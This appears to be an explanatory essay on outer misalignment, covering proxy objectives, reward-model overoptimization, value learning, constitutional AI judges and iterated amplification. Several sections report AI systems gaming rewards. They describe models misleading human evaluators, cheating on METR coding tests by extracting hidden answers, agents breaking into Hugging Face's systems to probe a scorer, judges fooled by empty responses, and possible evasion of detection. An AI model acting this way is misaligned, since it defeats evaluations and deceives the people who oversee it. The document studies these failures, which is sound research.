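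Developers can count sales, clicks or passed tests without understanding how a system achieved them, so they can use these counts to score a system far more capable than they are. Some results, such as those of Harth's long-term economic decisions, arrive too late for training. The optimal behavior is whatever makes the number largest. If the system can access the records, that may mean altering them, as with Bostrom's agent that takes over its own reward signal. Even if the records are secure, the number usually leaves out something people value.

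Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about such omissions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute i has a minimum, b_i. Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so once C reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

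Their example is a service that recommends articles and videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the robot shifts resources toward revenue and quality, it reaches 5, 5, 5 and 5, where total utility is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is only 10 there, so the robot continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, and total utility has fallen to 14.1, below the initial 16.

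As long as an ignored attribute is above its minimum, the robot has a reason to keep reducing it, because this frees resources for increasing the proxy. If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is therefore at its minimum.

This need not be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any such proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

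- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Under some technical assumptions, it holds if, for example, each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses than the unit before. The result does not depend on how the robot optimises. In the example, the loss was small because no attribute could fall below zero. If well-being could fall without limit, and each fall freed more resources for revenue, the loss would also be unlimited.

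The theorem does not imply that every incomplete objective is harmful. A thermostat's objective omits nearly everything people care about, but the thermostat does no harm because it cannot sacrifice those things to control the temperature. The robot in the model can make any trade-off that the constraint allows, so it more closely resembles a very capable system with wide powers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep the ignored attributes unchanged, so that any gain on a well-chosen proxy is a gain for the person. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the person to update the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most to her. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the robot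 might be wasteful, her safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Regular updating also makes the procedure depend on human judgment again, because she has to notice that community well-being is falling, and the designers left well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

An objective can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a theorem about rewards whose designers slightly confused a means with an end. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then take 999 unrewarded steps before it can reach the goal again, for an average of 0.1 per step. Holding the tool needed for the goal has no value in itself, but the designers mistakenly give it a reward of 5 per step. The best policy under this reward is to hold the tool forever and never use it.

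The pattern has exceptions. A program that checks formal proofs accepts a correct proof even if no mathematician can follow it, and if the program has no bugs, it rejects every wrong one. A system trained on its results could become far better than people at proving the theorems they give it, and the score would still be correct. The score in Go would also remain correct if a system played far better than people. In both cases, an exact test covers everything people want from the task, provided the system is confined to that task.

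The pattern therefore applies at most to tasks that have no exact test. It fits the simple objectives for those tasks, but that does not prove it fits every objective someone could devise. The theorem about omitted values does not prove this either, because a judge might take account of everything she values and still be wrong about how much of it she is getting.

### Training too hard on a copy of the judge

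A bad optimum might do little harm if developers stop training early enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can take the training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train a language model to score well on the reward model.

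Collecting enough human comparisons would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons and optimised answers against those smaller models. They could then compare the score used in training with the judge's score at every stage.

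They started with a language model that had learned to imitate human demonstrations. They then either trained it with reinforcement learning or used best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. To measure how far the results had moved from the imitator, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for one answer and about 6 for a thousand. With d as the square root of the divergence, the judge's score R, counted from its starting value, followed these formulas:

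best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly reflects the early gain, and β determines how quickly the curve bends downward. Each method has its own values of α and β. With best-of-n sampling, the judge's score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With any further optimisation, the answers score lower than those of the original imitator. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the result at 60,000.

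Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. Half of the apparent gain is false, but higher scores still predict better answers. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

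Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty on divergence from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. A larger language model did not reach its peak noticeably sooner, which is evidence against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a flawed score faster. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, and warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

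The objective was at fault in these experiments. The language models kept improving on the score used to train or select them, and nothing suggests that they pursued anything else. The problem also occurred without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging the results. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

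More data makes the reward model a better copy of the judge, but the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They derived this from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. It also fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires log M to be four times as large. Ignoring constants, a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

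The judge in both sets of experiments is right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also fail to match what people intend, for example when labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. More comparisons from the same labellers would not solve this, because the reward model would learn to match their false beliefs more accurately.

### Experiments with human judges

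In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained one model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In one version, the reward model had learned from human ratings of such arguments, and in another from users' comparisons of different models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena.

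They trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 people hired online, who judged the answers to questions, and 10 students with programming experience, who judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and they earned more money for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Their approval rose in every case, but the models barely became more accurate.

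| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. On this account, the objective was at fault because it rewarded approval, which the models learned to get.

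But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question these results. They examined the code and argued that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. For example, the training cut off part of the input. A model that cannot see the relevant part of a passage is unlikely to learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

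Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, a question-answering task, with the bugs fixed and a newer base model. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose above 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When they restored only the cut-off inputs, the model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return. The cut-off text alone therefore cannot explain the original result.

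The error rates in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, but the problems they found in the code make that result less trustworthy too. They say they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their corrected run fits the example of the judge with false beliefs, where a model that can work out the right answer but cannot yet predict the judge's mistakes does best by answering correctly.

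### Reward hacking in 2026

More recent evidence comes from systems trained to carry out long tasks. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

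METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests.

When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, its normal practice, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures reliable. A developer who counted only whether tests passed would have estimated a time horizon more than twenty times as long as METR's usual method did.

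OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its own documentation, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the published account, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was testing the model, not training it, so the cheating alone does not show whether the training objective was faulty. If the scoring programs used in training sometimes accepted cheats, the objective rewarded cheating, which would be outer misalignment. If training offered no chance to cheat, doing the task properly and getting a pass by any means would have earned the same reward, much as doors and red objects did in the maze. A model that learned to pursue the pass would then be inner-misaligned.

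In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many of the agents involved had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, on which fooling the scorer would earn a better score than honest work.

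In that sense the evaluation's measure was at fault, but a faulty measure leads to an attack only if the agents are pursuing the score. An agent trying to do what the designers wanted would have reported that its task was impossible. The incident is therefore evidence about what the models were pursuing. It does not show how they came to pursue it, because METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

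Developers can penalise cheating in later training only if they detect it. A model that cheats without getting caught scores as well as an honest model on tasks both can do, and better on tasks that neither can pass without cheating. METR warns that if future models show far fewer visible faults, they may have learned to evade detection.

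## Human values learned from data

A system that imitates people copies what they do, including what they do badly. If it could work out their goals, it could look for better ways to achieve them, and nobody would have to write the objective by hand. Bostrom was most hopeful about this kind of value learning, but he left open how a machine should infer people's values from evidence about them.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

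Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning takes a reward and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Suppose a driver takes the longer of two roads to work every morning, and only the shorter one has traffic lights. An IRL algorithm may explain her choice with a reward that penalises stopping more than the extra distance.

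The algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards with behaviour. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option, but then it could not explain a single slip. Many algorithms therefore assume that people tend to choose better options but make random errors:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. If β is 1 and she picks the first of two options nine times out of ten, the first must be worth log 9 (about 2.2) more to her than the second.

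*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in the plan of having a robot infer a person's reward and then adopt it. First, a robot that watched someone make her morning coffee would learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if the robot were not there. If she simply makes coffee efficiently, she teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

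### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game for two players, a human H and a robot R:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of possible world states, A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that describes the human's preferences. The R in the second pair of braces is the reward function. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. At the start, only the human learns θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The human therefore gains by teaching the robot about θ, and the robot gains by learning it, although neither is rewarded directly for doing so.

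In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At first it considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. She does better by making one of each, which the robot takes as a sign that she values them about equally.

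| What she makes | Reward from her items | What the robot then makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip, 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. When both players choose optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that collected the most reward.

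*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that the robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits for her decision, and she switches it off exactly when the action is harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because needless uncertainty makes it less useful.

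If the robot received her reward, and that reward covered everything that matters, the game's objective would be free of outer misalignment almost by definition. But only she knows θ, so no computer can calculate her reward during training. The robot can only maximise the reward it expects given its beliefs about θ, and those beliefs depend on an assumed rule for how θ produces her behaviour. Designers have to write down that rule instead of her values.

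### One choice, two opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot get this rule from observations of behaviour. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R.

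In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and with the shared cards she has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money.

She may want money. In that case she has looked at the cards and worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case she has judged from his manner that he has the tens, and she calls because she expects to lose. To put numbers on this, suppose a call wins or loses $100 and a fold changes nothing:

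| What Alice wants | Her estimate of her chance of winning | Expected money from calling | How she values that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | 95% | +$90 | +90 |
| To let Bob win | 20% | −$60 | +60 |

Calling is her best choice in both cases, but the two rewards are exact opposites. A robot that helped her win would do the worst possible thing if she wanted to lose.

We could try to settle the matter by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people would do this in practice, but they say we can interpret what we see only because we already assume a lot about how people think. Without such assumptions, more observations don't help, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Even if Alice wins money at every opportunity for the rest of her life, she may love money and be good at getting it,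 or she may hate money and be equally bad at avoiding it.

The second explanation sounds absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. If (p, R) explains her behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite. The second pair needs only a few extra symbols, so simplicity does not favour either one. Other pairs are probably simpler than the truth:

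- She has no preferences, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for everything she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she is perfectly rational.
- She gets −1 for everything she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always chooses the worst option.

Any correct explanation of a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and an empty explanation adds almost nothing more. A believable explanation also has to describe her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. A robot that preferred the shortest explanation would therefore tend to choose an empty one.

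Part of the argument is less rigorous because it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language and on the conjecture that believable explanations are longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method of separating preferences from mistakes. But the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

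### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A robot given enough of these assumptions could learn the rest from data. Designers could avoid guessing by looking inside a person's reasoning, since a program that calculates Alice's chances from the cards differs from one that calculates them from Bob's manner. But they would need to know what each part of the program represents, and nobody can yet read a brain in this way.

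Wrong assumptions can reverse the answer. Suppose a woman smokes on nine out of ten occasions when she could. By the formula above, with β at 1, she chooses as if smoking were worth 2.2 to her. Suppose the robot knows that the immediate pleasure is worth 3. The remaining −0.8 is the later harm to her health, multiplied by the weight she gives to the future when she chooses. The robot's conclusion depends on what it assumes about that weight:

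| Assumed weight on later harm | Inferred harm | Inferred total value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +2.2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.16 | 5 | −2 |

If the true weight is 0.16, a robot that assumes 0.4 is right that she neglects the future, but it still buys her cigarettes.

A robot can also misjudge a person's preferences if it is wrong about which options she had. If a shop has run out of juice and cola, a customer may buy water although she likes it least. A robot that believes all three were available concludes that she likes water best. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied such errors and found that some move the robot's estimate toward the opposite of the true reward.

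No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results in both directions. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, they could take any model and any record of behaviour and construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they liked, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. To do this they changed her behaviour only at the exact actions in the record, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also identified a condition that excludes such constructions and guarantees that

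expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. When it holds, every improvement in the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found simple cases where the condition fails. But in their simulations and in a test with recordings of real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

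This guarantee assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, so it does not address the problem of Alice and Bob. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. If two rewards are very small, the numerical difference between them is small even when they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way. By this measure, the common models of human behaviour cannot guarantee a good result if they are even slightly wrong about how a person discounts later rewards.

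Suppose a reward scheme gives a person 990 for entering a room and takes away 1,000 one step later, when she leaves. If she values a reward one step later at 99 per cent of its full value, the loss counts as 990 when she enters and cancels the gain. Her behaviour therefore can't show whether the scheme is part of her reward. A robot that attributes the scheme to her but uses 98 per cent values the loss at 980 and calculates that each visit is worth 10 to her. If all the amounts are multiplied by a thousand, the robot values each visit at 10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

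The results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward a person might have, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error under an extra condition. Skalse and Abate accept that designers might avoid the problem by excluding strange rewards in advance, as long as they keep the true one. They also note that the formula for noisy choice tolerates any error in β. Learning from behaviour may therefore work well enough in many ordinary tasks. But a false assumption matters more when a system searches for the highest reward, because the search can lead it far from the behaviour its designers observed.

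### What language models know

A language model learns from what people write as well as from records of what they do. People write that they wish they could stop smoking, that a friend acted out of spite, or that a decision was foolish. A model trained on this text can learn many of the assumptions people use to interpret one another. It would probably describe the smoker as wanting to quit. This assumes that her words are better evidence of her values than her actions are, but most people share that assumption.

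In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this progress should change the views of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They had described a problem of value identification, which is to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough for a machine to optimise safely. Barnett held that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate measure of human values.

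Barnett's point was that anyone can ask GPT-4 for its judgement and get an answer. A system might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or store them where nobody could read them, and its understanding would then be useless as an objective. He cautioned that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AI systems would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

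Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* was part of the dispute. In it, someone wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and the wish comes true when an explosion hurls her body out of it. Yudkowsky later added a note that he had never meant this as an argument that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He meant that an exact description of human values would be very long, so someone would have to get something very complicated into a machine's goals. Barnett answered that a system could instead have the simple goal of maximising whatever a certain function returns, since a reference to the function is short however complicated the function is.

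Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect function would not be enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI system pursue a chosen goal. He may be right, but his point is about inner alignment, so it does not support Harth's claim. Barnett's argument answers Harth only if the model's answers are good enough to use as the objective.

Soares doubted it. He thinks a machine that optimises for a language model's prediction of what people want would do much worse than one that optimises for what careful people want, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could lead to very different outcomes. Another participant thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after learning and thinking far more. Hubinger's test is closer to Barnett's meaning, since it requires only that the system do nothing people would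 judge bad. But the test applies to the best-scoring behaviour, and a function that is as accurate as an average person on ordinary questions can be badly wrong about the one plan that scores highest.

### The exchange about Bostrom

The dispute returned in late 2025 with John David Pressman's essay *Varieties of Doom*, which says that, contrary to Bostrom, AI systems will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they become superintelligent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Bostrom had never denied this. Pressman had quoted a passage about a machine that has the goal of making people happy and stimulates their brains instead. In that passage, Bostrom writes that the machine may well understand that nobody meant this.

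Pressman replied that his point was about timing. In Bostrom's examples, programmers have to define happiness in code before they have a machine that understands it. By the time the machine does, it already has the wrong goal and is too powerful for them to change it. Pressman argued that programmers who had an obedient machine with a good concept of happiness would use that concept to specify the goal, so Bostrom must have expected them not to have such a machine. Another commenter answered that Bostrom could have expected such a machine to exist and still doubted that anyone could use its concept to specify a goal. Human brains already contained a good concept of happiness in 2014, and nobody could put that concept into a program.

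Habryka was right about the quoted sentence, and Pressman eventually offered a clearer version of his own. But the point about timing fits Bostrom's discussion of value loading in chapter 12. Today's language models can represent much about human values while developers can still retrain them. Bostrom did not discuss this situation at any length, and it gives developers a way, unavailable to him, to write an objective. Pressman does not think this solves the problem. He expects bad results from simply training a system to please a language model, and says only that the task has gone from seemingly impossible to tricky.

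### A judge that reads principles

Several companies already use language models in this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). The developers write principles in ordinary language, such as preferring the less harmful answer. The model answers provocative prompts, criticises its answers using the principles, and rewrites them. The developers then train it to produce the rewritten answers.

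They then have the model produce pairs of answers, and a judge model reads a principle and chooses the answer that follows it better. These choices replace human comparisons about harm, although Bai and colleagues still used people to judge helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF. The reward model r learns from all the comparisons through a formula such as

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

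The principles affect the objective in this formula only through the judge's choices, so the model optimises a copy of the judge's interpretation of them rather than their wording.

OpenAI trained its o-series models, including o3 in 2025, with a related method that it introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024). The model learns the company's written safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. A judge model that can read the rules then scores the answers. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from the judge to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks good.

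In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which mostly explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes. Claude uses the document to create training examples and rank possible answers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model (2025) partly by having the model compare its own answers using written criteria.

A team can run these procedures as written, which Bostrom thought would not be true of hand-written values. Nobody has to define harm in terms of computer memory, and anyone can dispute a published principle. A judge model can also make far more comparisons than a company could afford to pay people to make.

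But the judge needs factual knowledge as well as knowledge of what people value. Suppose it follows a principle of preferring honest answers, and gives 10 points to an answer with convincing sources, 6 to an admission of ignorance, and 0 to an answer whose sources it recognises as invented. It recognises 95 per cent of invented sources on famous subjects and 20 per cent on obscure ones. When the model doesn't have the answer, inventing sources therefore earns an average of 0.5 points on famous subjects and 8 on obscure ones. The highest-scoring policy is to admit ignorance about famous subjects and invent sources about obscure ones. The judge already counts inventing a source as dishonest but lacks information about which books exist, so a longer or wiser constitution would not change the result.

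The same problem appears with plans. A judge may know that people would hate a plan that ruins their savings and still fail to predict that a particular plan will do so. Barnett's argument is strongest when the judge is given a full and correct description of the outcome and asked whether it is good. In training, the judge often has to work out the outcome from an answer written by a model that is rewarded when the judge errs in the model's favour.

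Some evidence suggests that models exploit such mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained their model too long, it became too harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Moonshot AI gave its judge extra rules against opening compliments and explanations of why an answer is good, to stop the model from winning comparisons that way. The company also warned that its criteria may favour confident answers to questions with no clear answer.

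Zhao and colleagues report a more extreme case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). In one training run, a model stopped solving problems and produced only short opening phrases, such as a statement that it would think step by step. The judge, a language model that had been given the correct answers, marked many of these empty responses as correct. Zhao and colleagues then trained a new judge on examples of such responses, and it almost never accepted them. The original judge was checking answers rather than applying a constitution, but the case shows that a judge can reward empty responses even when it has all the information it needs.

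Developers noticed these faults and could change the principles or retrain the judge, but they may miss an invented source as easily as the judge does. A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes, and a developer can give it a search engine to look up sources. But the model it judges also becomes more capable, and training rewards that model for finding the mistakes that remain. Alex Turner thinks developers should avoid any plan that needs a judge able to withstand this search for its mistakes.

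The objective fails Hubinger's test when the judge is known to make serious mistakes of this kind, because the best-scoring behaviour exploits them. Nobody has shown whether a judge without such mistakes is possible. Language models have made it much easier to specify what people value in a training procedure, but it is still hard to check whether a very capable system's work matches those values, and a judge may need help from other models to do so.

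## Amplification: a human judge helped by copies of the model

A person who can't check a difficult piece of work alone may be able to check it with good assistants. In iterated amplification, a training scheme proposed by Paul Christiano, the assistants are copies of the model she is training. Each version of the model helps her give better answers, and the next version learns from those answers.

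### The algorithm

Call the person H. The basic scheme has four steps:

1. Train a model, A₁, to imitate H's answers. It is slightly less able than H but much faster.
2. Let H answer harder questions with A₁'s help. She splits each question into smaller ones, puts those to A₁, and uses the replies to write her own answer.
3. Train a new model, A₂, to imitate the answers H gives with A₁'s help.
4. Give H access to A₂ instead, and repeat.

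The second step is amplification. Researchers often call the imitation steps distillation, because they compress the slow work of H and many copies of a model into one fast model. H has a better assistant each time, though she doesn't improve.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Real results would take about ten years, and a person's unaided judgement may be poor. With copies of the model to help her, she can ask which design serves more people, what each one costs and what could go wrong. The copies can split these questions further, for instance by asking which routes each design serves badly. She then decides how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth. Nothing outside the process defines a good answer, so the model has to learn her values from how she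 asks questions and combines the replies.

The game-playing program AlphaZero learned through a similar loop. Searching through possible moves makes the current player stronger, and training on the results of the search then produces a better player. In Go, this loop corrects its own mistakes because the rules determine who won, whereas amplification relies only on H's judgement.

H alone could not answer enough questions to train a large model, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict which sub-questions she will ask and how she will combine the replies. H′ then does most of her work, but H keeps supplying new examples because the assistant's replies change during training.

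### HCH

Amp(M), as before, is H answering with M's help. Suppose for now that every imitation is perfect. Then:

A₁ = H

A₂ = Amp(A₁) = H consulting copies of H

A₃ = Amp(A₂) = H consulting copies of H who consult copies of H

Each round adds a layer to the tree. If the process converges, adding another layer eventually changes nothing, and M = Amp(M). In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for the essay's title. The abbreviation contains itself because each human in the tree can consult another tree of the same kind.

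The imitative version of the scheme penalises any difference between M and Amp(M), so a model with the best possible score behaves like HCH. Hubinger therefore argues that the outer alignment of this version depends on whether HCH is aligned. He is hopeful because HCH consists entirely of people, and the designers can choose those people and influence what they do. Imitation also removes the incentive to please a judge, because the model's score gets worse if it gives a more flattering answer than HCH would.

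HCH could still be misaligned. Hubinger allows that the people in it might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. If each person passes on the most convincing argument she receives, which seems sensible, the argument left after many layers will be the one that was best at convincing people, and it may be false.

A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* raised the more basic doubt that most people with enormous power would probably destroy themselves by accident. Another commenter thought the scheme didn't need a person with perfect values, only units in the tree that were each cheap and honest. An honest unit, in this sense, puts all its effort into the question it receives and communicates in plain English that the operator can read. Even then, the safety of the final answer depends on how people combine the honest answers.

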